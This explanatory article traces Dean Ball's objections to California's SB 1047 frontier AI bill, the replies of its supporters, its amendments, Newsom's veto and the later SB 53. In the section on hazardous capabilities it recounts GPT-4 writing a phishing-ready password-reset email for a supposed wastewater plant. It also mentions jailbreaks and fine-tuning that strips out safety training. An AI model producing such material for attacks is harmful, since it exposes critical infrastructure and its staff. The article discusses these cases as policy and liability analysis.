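# Dean Ball's critique of California's SB 1047: his objections, the supporters' replies and the amendments

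## What SB 1047 proposed and who argued about it

SB 1047 was a California bill on the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence. It would have required companies that train the most powerful AI models to test them, write safety plans and withhold models that posed an unreasonable danger. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Fortune (2024) listed Nancy Pelosi and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the opponents, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, among the supporters.

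Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, was an early critic of the bill. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, a post from August 2024, he recalled seeing over dinner that the text was out and staying up until one in the morning to read it and write his first critique. He was still arguing about the bill after Governor Newsom vetoed it.

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that helps draft and promote it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists three sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described the drafting on Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast debate with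 Ball. He said that Wiener announced in mid-2023 that he meant to legislate on the subject, then asked the three groups to help develop the idea. According to Calvin, Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions on the text.

### A developer's duties under the first text

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) set out duties for developers that began before a model was trained and continued throughout its life. Before training, a developer had to determine whether the model would be a "covered model". The February version defined this as a model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train, or one of similar performance; later versions changed the test. Derivative models, meaning copies of an existing model, modified or not, and combinations of a model with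 other software, needed no certificate of their own, but the original developer's duties extended to them.

If the model was covered, the developer had to decide, still before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and to allow for what other people might do to the model later, such as training it further on new data (fine-tuning), connecting it to tools or stripping out its safeguards. A hazardous capability was the capacity to enable a critical harm that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The text listed four kinds of critical harm:

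- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be criminal if a person did the same
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

A capability counted even if it surfaced only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

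A developer that could make the determination would send a certificate, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology, and would then be exempt from most of the remaining duties. A developer could also certify a model that would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already certified, or than one the bill didn't cover that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities.

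A developer that could not certify its model could still train it under certain conditions. It needed cybersecurity that could stop sophisticated attackers from stealing the model, and a way to shut the model down completely. It had to follow "covered guidance", which included federal and state guidance, industry best practice and the work of standards bodies. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, which was central to every version of the bill. The protocol had to specify which tests and results would rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. It also had to describe the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not begin training.

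After training, the developer had to test the model and could certify at that point if the result was good enough. Otherwise, it could release the model only with reasonable safeguards against anyone using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm. It also had to set rules for developers of derivatives and make the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable.

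Each year after an uncertified model's release, the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a certification of compliance that described the model's hazardous capabilities and assessed the risk that the protocol would fail to contain them. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that make the model work). The Attorney General could sue over breaches, and a court could award damages or order the model shut down or deleted. It could also impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

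Other parts of the bill figured less in the dispute with Ball. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, protected employees who reported violations, and directed the state to set up a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

### Versions, votes and the veto

SB 1047 was amended ten times in six and a half months, five times in each house, according to BillSponsor's legislative tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*. The fullest guides to the summer changes are the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), for the June amendments, and Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

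| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces the bill. |
| 20 March to 16 May | Five rounds of Senate amendments. During the spring a "limited duty exemption" replaces the positive safety determination. |
| 21 May | The Senate passes the bill, 32–1. |
| 5 June | First Assembly amendments. The June text has a $100 million cost floor for covered models. |
| 18 June to 3 July | Two Assembly committees approve the bill with changes. The limited duty exemption goes and a Board of Frontier Models comes in. |
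| 15 August | The Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the bill, 11–3, with a large set of amendments that, among other things, remove the Frontier Model Division. |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill, 48–16. |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9. |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill, objecting that it sorts models by cost and size and not by actual risk. |
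| September 2025 | The legislature passes SB 53, a narrower bill about transparency, and Newsom signs it. |

(Slightly different counts are in circulation. Wiener's same-day press releases, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave 49–15 and 29–9.)

The version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that reached Newsom no longer let developers exempt themselves from the main duties by self-certification. It required every developer of a covered model to write a safety and security protocol before training and publish it with redactions. Developers also had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor each year. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or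 materially enabling a critical harm.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill, given in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), only partly overlap with Ball's objections. Newsom complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Ball also wanted the law to address what people do with AI. But Newsom added that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as big ones, and that regulating only big models could give the public false comfort. Taken literally, this is an argument for covering more models. He also rejected the view that California had no role to play, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" while Congress did nothing. After the veto, Ball warned in a post called "What Comes After SB 1047?"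 that attempts to over-regulate AI would probably continue, according to a summary by AHI (the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits).

The next attempt was SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), it requires developers that pass 10^26 FLOP in training and $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on their risk assessments with each new frontier model. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish staff who warn about catastrophic risks. The law sets no particular safety standard, and its largest penalty is $1 million. Ball had already praised this part of SB 1047 on a Lawfare podcast after the veto, calling transparency about safety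 plans "just a good idea in general for the industry".

### Dean Ball's position

Ball had spent much of his earlier career on state and local policy, at the Manhattan Institute and then at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to CSIS's *The State and Local AI Regulation Landscape with Dean Ball*. He wrote his first post on the bill, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, while at Hoover, and it carries a note that nothing in the newsletter represents the views of Hoover or Stanford. He moved to the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, as a research fellow on AI at the start of April 2024, according to AHI's announcement. He was there when he debated Calvin in May.

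The first post opens with two caveats. Ball is not a lawyer and warned that he might get legal nuances wrong, which matters because much of the later dispute was about how courts would interpret words like "reasonable". He also assumed that open-source AI is a net good for both innovation and safety, an assumption he called important but not make-or-break. His argument still relies heavily on it, because a reader who thinks it reckless to publish a powerful model's weights could accept Ball's account of what the bill would do to open models and count it in the bill's favor.

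Ball's objections to particular clauses reflected a general view, which he put most plainly on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or computing, and that governments do not normally set up a central regulator for everything people do with such a technology. A federal commission sets standards for sending electricity between states, but no department of electricity supervises how people use it. He did not oppose all AI laws, but he wanted every agency to deal with AI in its own field, through "5,000,000 small things" rather than one big bill.

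Ball therefore argued that the law should mainly govern what people do with AI. In February he pointed out that the harms listed in the bill were already illegal, and that police and regulators already spent heavily on preventing them. He thought it was a category mistake to make toolmakers vouch for their tools, since Apple, for example, cannot guarantee that a MacBook it has yet to build will never be used by a criminal. In April he sent a short version of the argument to the economist Tyler Cowen, who chairs Mercatus. It appeared on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), and in it Ball asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had first had to sign such a guarantee on pain of jail.

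In a later post, *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball predicted that rules regulating models would be abused over time, however well they were drafted, because the models a safety office oversees would also threaten the incomes of teachers, doctors and lawyers, who have political influence. By August he had reduced his objections to three: a regulator exposed to that kind of pressure, a duty to meet safety standards that did not exist, and liability rules that would make open frontier models difficult or impossible.

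Ball's view of what AI rules should apply to has since shifted somewhat. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. They still rejected SB 1047's approach, but accepted that the biggest developers may need their own rules, a departure from leaving AI to each agency in its own field. SB 53, with its revenue test, goes part of the way toward regulating by developer. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser. In June 2026 he told Axios, in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), that he would lead a new OpenAI team working on frontier policy and internal governance.

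### The people who answered him

Of Ball's opponents, Calvin was the closest to the drafting. He debated Ball on the Cognitive Revolution in May and August 2024, and the first debate showed that they shared many instincts. Calvin described himself as a critic of needless bureaucracy who favored building more housing and reforming the Food and Drug Administration. He also said he was very uncertain about AI. But he would not accept leaving safety testing to the companies' discretion, because he thought the commercial pressure to ship quickly was too strong. He worried more and more that malicious people would use the largest models for biological attacks or severe attacks on infrastructure. He considered the bill moderate and invited amendments to its definitions, though he defended its general structure.

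Steve Newman, an entrepreneur who helped create what became Google Docs, joined them, and Nathan Labenz hosted and gave his own views. Labenz told listeners that the bill was neither a sweeping power grab against technology nor a ploy to shield big companies from competition. But he sympathized with Ball's fear that a new agency could exploit vague wording to expand its powers, and he suggested several possible amendments.

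Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, answered at much greater length. His *Guide to SB 1047* covers the August text provision by provision and addresses, by name, Ball and Cowen's warning that regulators, once they exist, look for things to regulate. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he also complained that lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims" had pushed Wiener to change the covered-model definition in a way that severely weakened the bill.

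The most direct reply to Ball's general view came in Mowshowitz's post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, although Mowshowitz was responding to Newsom. Mowshowitz argued that if developers may build dangerous systems unsafely and the law only restricts what people do with them afterwards, nobody can enforce those restrictions on the users, let alone on the systems. The argument is strongest for open models, since a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It is weaker for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can still cut off a customer.

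## Which models the bill covered, and what that meant for open models

A developer whose model fell outside the definition of a covered model had no tests to run and no safety plan to write, so the reach of SB 1047 depended on that definition. The February text gave three ways for a model to fall under it:

- It took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.
- Its developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well as such a model on the usual benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models (the benchmark clause).
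- It fell below "the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but had "otherwise similar general capability" (the general-capability clause).

### Ball's February argument

Ball at first had little objection to the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. He guessed that it came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and he thought it high enough that even GPT-4 might fall below it. Safety advocates liked a high threshold because only companies with billions to spend could reach it. In Hyperdimensional, Ball objected that the benchmark clause removed this limit. The bill applied to any model that matched the big ones, however little it had cost to train, and developers of open models compete on efficiency. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in 2022, was then among the best and largest. By early 2024, he wrote, a new open model matched or beat it almost every week at a small fraction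 of its size. If the same happened with models trained with 10^26 FLOP, startups would be building covered models too.

A reader who worked for a small Californian AI company disagreed in the comments on Hyperdimensional, writing that training a covered model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that anyone with that much money could afford a compliance team. Ball replied that the cost would not stay that high for long, unless a war over Taiwan or a jump in energy prices kept it from falling.

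The general-capability clause baffled Ball. The text never defined the "relevant threshold" or specified what a model's capability had to be similar to. He acknowledged that this might just be sloppy drafting, but he could imagine someone applying the clause to every general-purpose model.

Ball thought the positive safety determination was hard to make even for a closed model. He gave GPT-4 a request in broken English, supposedly from the IT director of a wastewater plant, and it wrote a polished email telling all employees to reset their passwords. A hacker would only have to add a malicious link and fake the sender's address. With an open model, users can also disable the safety features. A developer that could not make the determination would have to prevent misuse of copies it no longer controlled, so Ball concluded that such a model could not be open, or even run privately on a customer's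 own device. He therefore claimed that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", possibly throughout the country.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz replied soon afterwards that at least one of them had badly misread the bill. He thought at most three existing models might qualify, none of them open: GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude. He had doubts about Claude. He said the next companies with reason to worry were Mistral and Meta, which are not small startups. He added that most open models are derivatives, so a company that adapted Meta's Llama could leave the safety question to Meta.

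He also argued, more bluntly, that if any requirement to be safe amounts to a ban on open models, then the critics are really conceding that open models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this.

On the Cognitive Revolution in May, Labenz cited some evidence for the premise. The research group FAR AI had found that a little fine-tuning is often enough to undo a model's safety training, and that this can happen by accident when someone only wants the model to chat in a particular style. Ball's February post relied on much the same fact, so the two sides mostly disagreed about how to respond to it. Labenz asked him to imagine a Llama 4 that could find unknown security holes and whose refusals anyone could train away. Ball said he would not want Meta to release it, but he expected Meta's leaders and shareholders to reach the same conclusion, and he didn't want the law to decide for them. Calvin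 didn't want the decision to depend on how Mark Zuckerberg felt on a particular day.

The claim of a ban was too strong for the models of early 2024, because no open model exceeded the bill's threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3, still in training that spring, was expected to use about 4×10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold. But Ball had written about *new* open models, and the fact that existing ones fell below the threshold doesn't settle what would happen to those.

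Ball was right that the benchmark clause would cover more models over time. The spring amendments dropped the general-capability clause and tied the benchmark clause to the performance that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could reach in 2024. This made the threshold clearer, but models that reach a fixed 2024 level get cheaper to train every year. Mowshowitz accepted this in a question-and-answer post that spring, writing that by 2027 smaller models might perform well enough to bring many more companies under the bill. He admitted that the exemption for models weaker than an already exempt one might not help these companies, because perhaps nobody at that level could claim the first exemption in good faith.

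He still wanted to keep the clause, because he saw computing power as a stand-in for capability, and a cheap model can do as much damage as an expensive one with the same abilities. Ball saw cheap models as the way startups could compete. The two largely agreed about what the clause would do but disagreed about whether that was good.

### Who answers for a modified model

Mowshowitz did find a flaw in the clause on derivatives, which set no limit on how much further training a derivative could have. If another company trained Llama 3 with a further 10^27 FLOP and produced a far more powerful model, the spring text would still treat the result as a derivative, so Meta rather than that company would be responsible for it. Critics pointed out that the same could happen to the developer of any open model, however harmless. Mowshowitz doubted that a court would allow it, but he called the clause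 poorly worded and proposed that the new developer take over responsibility once its own training passed 10^26 FLOP or a quarter of the computing power used to train the original model, whichever was lower.

He still wanted the original developer to be responsible below that line. One critic had compared the clause to a ban on selling blank books, since a buyer might write anything in them. Mowshowitz thought the comparison worked only if the fine-tuning cost about as much as the original training. He argued that if someone can turn a model into a chemical weapons assistant by cheaply training it on a few manuals, most of the help came from the original model. Labenz suggested a similar limit in the May debate. Calvin agreed that stripping out safeguards at little cost was different from spending 10 or 50 percent of the original training budget.

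### What the amendments changed

Amendments in early summer removed the benchmark clause. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a model was now covered only if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 FLOP.

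Under the February version of the bill, falling computing costs would have brought more developers under its rules, but the cost floor meant that a model was no longer covered once it became cheap enough to train. That was still some way off in 2024. Labenz put the computing cost of Meta's largest Llama 3 at about $200 million, which implies about $500 million for 10^26 FLOP.

The same text also gave the regulator, the Frontier Model Division, a new power to set both computing thresholds from 2027. The $100 million floor limited how far the division could lower the threshold for newly trained models. Fine-tuning had no dollar floor, so the division could in principle have lowered that threshold until a small company that adapted an open model had the full duties of a developer.

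Ball had raised this danger in May, before that text appeared. He said that thresholds based on a company's size have their own problems, because some companies stay just below them, but that companies generally want to grow. Since companies also want to use less computing power, he expected the regulator to come under pressure to keep lowering a computing threshold. Calvin replied that the division could only issue guidance, and that the drafters had considered and rejected giving it the power to make rules on the threshold. The early-summer text later gave it that power.

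Developers of open models had also worried about the requirement that they be able to shut a model down. The spring text referred to computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", which Mowshowitz read as excluding copies that other people had downloaded. The later wording made this exclusion clear by covering only models "controlled by a developer". *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li still argued that people would hesitate to build on a model that someone might switch off. After the change, this objection was weak for anyone running a downloaded copy on their own machines. It was slightly stronger for customers who rented very large computing clusters, because the bill also required cluster operators to be able to cut them off.

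Another reader then told Ball, under his first post on Hyperdimensional, that the bill now met all of his concerns, possibly thanks to him. The reader wrote that the benchmark clause, the positive safety determination and hazardous capabilities were all gone. The wastewater email no longer counted either, because the bill now excluded harms from information that people could find without a covered model. Ball agreed that the bill had improved "a great deal". He remained a critic, but the definition of a covered model was not among the main reasons he gave.

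Calvin explained that under the August amendments, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would never count as a developer, and that no agency could change this figure. Fine-tuners also needed to count only the computing they used themselves, since they might not know how much earlier developers had used. Mowshowitz stressed in his *Guide to SB 1047* that only a new law could extend the bill to anyone below the dollar thresholds. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization whose podcast had interviewed Calvin, no existing model met the bill's requirements as of 23 August.

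The table shows how three versions of the bill would apply to two hypothetical models. One is a new model that costs $20 million to train and performs as well as a 10^26 FLOP model. The other is a $2 million fine-tune of a covered open model.

| Version | New model trained for $20 million | $2 million fine-tune of a covered open model |
|---|---|---|
| February | Covered through the benchmark clause. Its developer has the full duties unless it can certify the model. | The fine-tuner has no duties. The original developer answers for the result. |
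| Early summer | Not covered. Nobody has duties. | The same as in February, but from 2027 the regulator could lower the threshold and make the fine-tuner a developer. |
| Final | Not covered. Nobody has duties. | The fine-tuner has no duties, and no agency can change that. The original developer must still take reasonable care over such versions. |

The bill's wording complicates the last cell. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to Newsom, lists fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Taken literally, the $2 million version is neither a covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting error, because Ball, Calvin and Labenz all discussed the bill as if small fine-tunes remained the original developer's responsibility.

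### What Ball still objected to in August

By August, Ball had softened his claim about a ban. He explained in Hyperdimensional that the bill might still rule out open models at future frontiers, but not at the then-current one. He thought it at least put open models in a kind of purgatory.

His main objection was that the bill made developers responsible for other people's fine-tunes. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, recorded that month, he said that Meta would be legally responsible for the vast majority of versions of Llama 4, whatever apps they were used in. He guessed that Meta might try to keep the model out of California, perhaps through its license. Calvin replied that the bill also applied to companies headquartered in the state, so Meta would have to leave Menlo Park as well, and Ball readily admitted his mistake. Calvin also said that Meta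 had to take reasonable care with these versions but did not have to guarantee anything about them, though the reasonable care standard had problems of its own.

Ball also complained that the bill ignored trade-offs. It required developers of open models to take reasonable steps against dangerous fine-tunes, but those steps might make the model worse. His example was a training method that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had recently worked on, which made it hard for users to restore abilities a model's developer had removed. Ball liked the idea and thought it might come close to a silver bullet, but it seemed to make models "a little bit dumber". If the method worked well, he said, it would be clear what reasonable care meant for an open model, and anyone who spent a fortune getting around the protection could take the blame. Newman thought progress on such methods was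 the best result to hope for from the bill, and Calvin expected the bill to encourage it. In 2024 the research was too new to show who was right.

Ball also objected to the yearly statement, which had to assess how a developer's safety plan might fall short. He called it a mandatory letter in which developers of open models would have to declare their models "less secure" than closed ones, and he was sure that someone would use it against them. The bill that the California Legislature passed did not require that comparison, and developers of closed models had to make the same assessment. They would have had weaknesses to report too, since Ball himself noted that users can get around the safeguards of nearly all models. But an honest developer of an open model would have had to write that anyone could permanently remove the model's safeguards, so Ball was probably right that the statement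 would make open models look less secure.

Labenz, who wanted Newsom to sign the bill, had the opposite worry, that the $10 million fine-tuning threshold was too high. Hardly anyone spends that much on fine-tuning, and many jobs cost between $5 and $100, so almost all of the responsibility would stay with the first developer. He considered this potentially unfair to Meta and too easy on companies that build products on top of its models, especially if they sell autonomous agents. The final text left even more responsibility with the first developer than he suggested. A fine-tuner became responsible only after passing both $10 million and 3×10^25 FLOP, and at Labenz's own price for Llama 3, that much computing cost about $150 million.

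Ball and Labenz both worried about the burden on Meta, but a lower threshold would have moved some of it to the small developers the August amendment protected. Wiener was content with the $10 million line and, according to Kohler, cited it as proof that he had listened to the open-source community. Yoshua Bengio was more worried about the models themselves. He argued that the harm from an open model may be irreversible, and that banning illegal activity in the terms of service would not prevent it.

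### Regulating developers instead of models

In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that a law based on training compute would miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Their main example was OpenAI's o1, which came out around the time of the veto and improved its answers by "thinking" for longer. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later the small o3-mini matched o1 at both.

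They also thought that training compute was becoming hard to measure, because it was unclear whether a developer should count the computing power used to generate artificial training data or spent on a run that failed and had to restart, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release. They opposed using dangerous abilities as the test too, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

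Their alternative was to regulate the company. In their sample wording, a law would apply to anyone who had spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The company would have to deal with risks from all of its work, including stolen research secrets and sabotage by its own staff, which a law about individual models can easily miss. Deciding whether the law applies would also no longer depend on when a modified model becomes a new one.

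This would protect startups better than the February text did, but it would not cover the $20 million model. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged that dangerous abilities might one day spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they had no very good answer if that happened. They wrote that strict rules on who may own or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They were confident about only one measure, heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

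## Liability and safety standards that did not yet exist

Ball also argued that nobody knew how to carry out the duties SB 1047 placed on developers of covered models. Under the February text, a developer had to consider before training whether it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. In Hyperdimensional, Ball accepted that developers could forecast a model's scores on coarse benchmarks, but wrote that they could not forecast every specific ability, because models often pick up new ones during training. By August he had broadened the objection, complaining in Hyperdimensional that the bill required safety standards "that simply do not exist".

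Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, largely agreed. It told the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

### The password email

In Ball's example, GPT-4 wrote a password-reset email for a supposed IT director at a wastewater plant. The email was meant for a phishing attack, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks people into giving away their passwords. (GPT-4 had also written the request for the email, in broken English.) A real IT director might send the same request, so the model cannot distinguish the attack from legitimate use.

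The damage from the email depends on how well the plant protects its systems, which the model's developer knows nothing about. Ball asked how any company could rule out the risk for every piece of critical infrastructure. When he retold the story on Marginal Revolution in April, he asked whether writing such an email would count as using the model for an attack, and answered "quite possibly so".

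The bill's definition of a hazardous capability makes that answer doubtful. A capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, and a criminal can get a fluent email from a friend or a much weaker model. The example still points to a real difficulty, because a developer had to rule out every way its model might make a large attack much easier, even after others had modified the model.

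Mowshowitz conceded part of this in the spring. He agreed that nobody had a reliable defense against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), so he advised developers to assume that jailbreaks would succeed and to test their models accordingly. He thought he could honestly vouch for the models then on the market. If developers could not do that for a future model, he thought they should change their release plans, and that this was part of the bill's purpose. He also suggested wording to make clear that general help with tasks like email or payroll was not a hazardous capability, even if a criminal benefited from it.

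Ball also raised the more basic question of whether the maker of a general tool should be liable for its misuse at all. In August he asked readers to imagine a law from 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm people did with their computers. He thought everyone knew that such a law would have made computing worse.

Anthropic had answered a version of this argument in its July letter. It agreed that courts would rightly refuse to blame a laptop maker for a terrorist attack planned on a laptop, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But developers can train an AI system to refuse destructive tasks, so in Anthropic's view they have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Refusal training works well for a request to design a weapon but much less well for the password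 email, which looks like ordinary office work. Ball had probably chosen that example for this reason.

### Perjury, the certificate and covered guidance

Developers had to submit the certificate under penalty of perjury. Ball concluded that whoever signed it "would be guilty of a felony" if they were wrong about the model's safety, even if they had nothing to do with the harm that followed. This was a mistake because, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explained, a person commits perjury in California only by willfully stating something they know to be false. Wiener told critics in the technology industry that neither a good-faith mistake nor an incorrect prediction about a model was perjury. Mowshowitz added that federal prosecutors bring only 300 to 400 perjury cases a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases.

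An executive who signed the certification while withholding test results that contradicted it did risk jail. According to Brookings, some critics also feared that an ambitious prosecutor would abuse the provision. But in Ball's version of the Apple story, the founders would have risked jail only if they lied.

Mowshowitz's first reply to Ball, *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024), called the certificate an "escape clause" because a developer that could not certify its model before training could train it anyway and try again to certify it afterwards. He wrote, "But no one is saying you cannot train, unless I am missing something?"

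Mowshowitz was right that the certificate was optional, but he missed that the bill's February text also required a developer without one to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained after its other precautions. Ball had quoted this duty in the post Mowshowitz was answering. The duty was far from a general ban on training, but it would have banned training for some models.

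Mowshowitz later argued that the bill excused honest mistakes. By his account of the spring version, a developer that wrongly claimed the new limited duty exemption in good faith would face no penalty if it reported the error within 30 days and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other rules.

The February text that Ball criticized had no such grace period. A developer would have lost protection if its determination was "unreasonable", meaning that the developer had overlooked risks or weaknesses in testing that a comparable developer or a recognized safety body had identified. This implies that a developer who was reasonable but wrong would have kept its protection, though this was not explicit in the text.

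Ball's objection to "covered guidance" was stronger. The term included government guidance, industry practice, the work of standards bodies, and any safety standards that academic and nonprofit experts generally recognized. Ball pointed out that developers had to follow all of it, and implied that these sources could contradict one another.

Mowshowitz replied that the law does not work that way. He expected California to decide which outside standards were applicable, and he doubted that an illegal practice could count as an industry best practice. But the February text required uncertified developers to "implement all covered guidance" and required those seeking a certificate to "incorporate" all of it. The word "applicable" limited the guidance from government and standards bodies, but not the standards that academic and nonprofit experts recognized. A court would probably have handled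 a contradiction sensibly, but developers would have had to guess until it ruled. Later drafts weakened the duty, and the final bill required developers only to "consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance.

### The August amendments

Calvin's overview of the August amendments includes four changes that bear on these objections:

- Developers would send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, no longer under penalty of perjury. The bill created no new criminal liability, although existing law on giving false documents to a public agency still applied.
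- "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout.
- Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety.
- A harm counted only if the developer's model had caused or "materially enabled" it.

Reasonable assurance is an auditing term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. In the February text, a safety plan had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. Opponents often described this as having to prove a model safe, although Brookings noted that a later version of the bill expressly stated that the term did not mean full or practical certainty. Reasonable care is probably a lower standard, but courts have been interpreting it for centuries. Brookings expected the change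 to reasonable care to make safety work less rigorous but the law more certain.

Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* illustrates reasonable care with a driver who crashes after speeding through a stop sign at night with her headlights off. She is liable because a prudent person would have taken more care. The standard requires weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk it reduces, which partly answers Ball's complaint that the bill ignored trade-offs. Mowshowitz also admitted that judges and juries ultimately decide what reasonable care means.

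The February version of the bill allowed penalties for any violation but injunctions (court orders to do or stop something) only in response to harm or an imminent danger. The final version reversed this by limiting the penalties and letting the Attorney General seek an injunction earlier. Brookings was therefore wrong to report that the state could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained that a court could order a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability before any critical harm occurred. Calvin noted that California courts set a high bar for injunctions, granting them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

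The California Legislature's final text allowed a penalty for any injury or property damage caused by a violation of the bill, even if it was not a critical harm. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million, but damages could have cost the company far more.

The phrase "materially enabled" was meant to protect developers whose models made little difference. In Calvin's example, a criminal modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. The original developer would not be liable if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

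### What Anthropic asked for

Many of these changes followed Anthropic's July letter, which offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. Anthropic wanted every company that spent more than $100 million on training a model to publish a safety plan, but it wanted the state to stay out of the plan's contents. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow a plan, if it lied about its plan, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its plan fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the disaster.

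Wiener accepted part of this. The amendments removed the perjury provision, narrowed the penalties, and made the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. But the bill still prescribed much of what a plan had to cover, and the Attorney General could still ask for an injunction before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the old bill and its own proposal. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but was not certain.

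Ball had liked the July letter and hoped it would lead to a compromise. He read it as making a developer's liability depend entirely or largely on its safety plan, though he admitted that some people disputed this. On that reading, a developer would be liable if its model caused a critical harm and its plan was weaker than those of its peers. The final bill made the plan one consideration among several, and Ball thought that something important had been lost.

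The letter supports both readings. Its summary makes a defective plan the reason for liability, much as Ball described. But under its specific amendments, the plan's quality would be only "a factor" in judging reasonable care, and the legislature adopted something very similar. The final text made four considerations "relevant but not conclusive": the plan's quality, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

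The idea also predated Anthropic's letter. The February bill would have required the new regulator to draft model jury instructions, for lawsuits by injured people, that took similar factors into account.

### Ball's fear of strict liability

Because a good safety plan would not guarantee protection, Ball feared the result would be "in essence, strict liability" for frontier developers, especially those with open models. Strict liability means that a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

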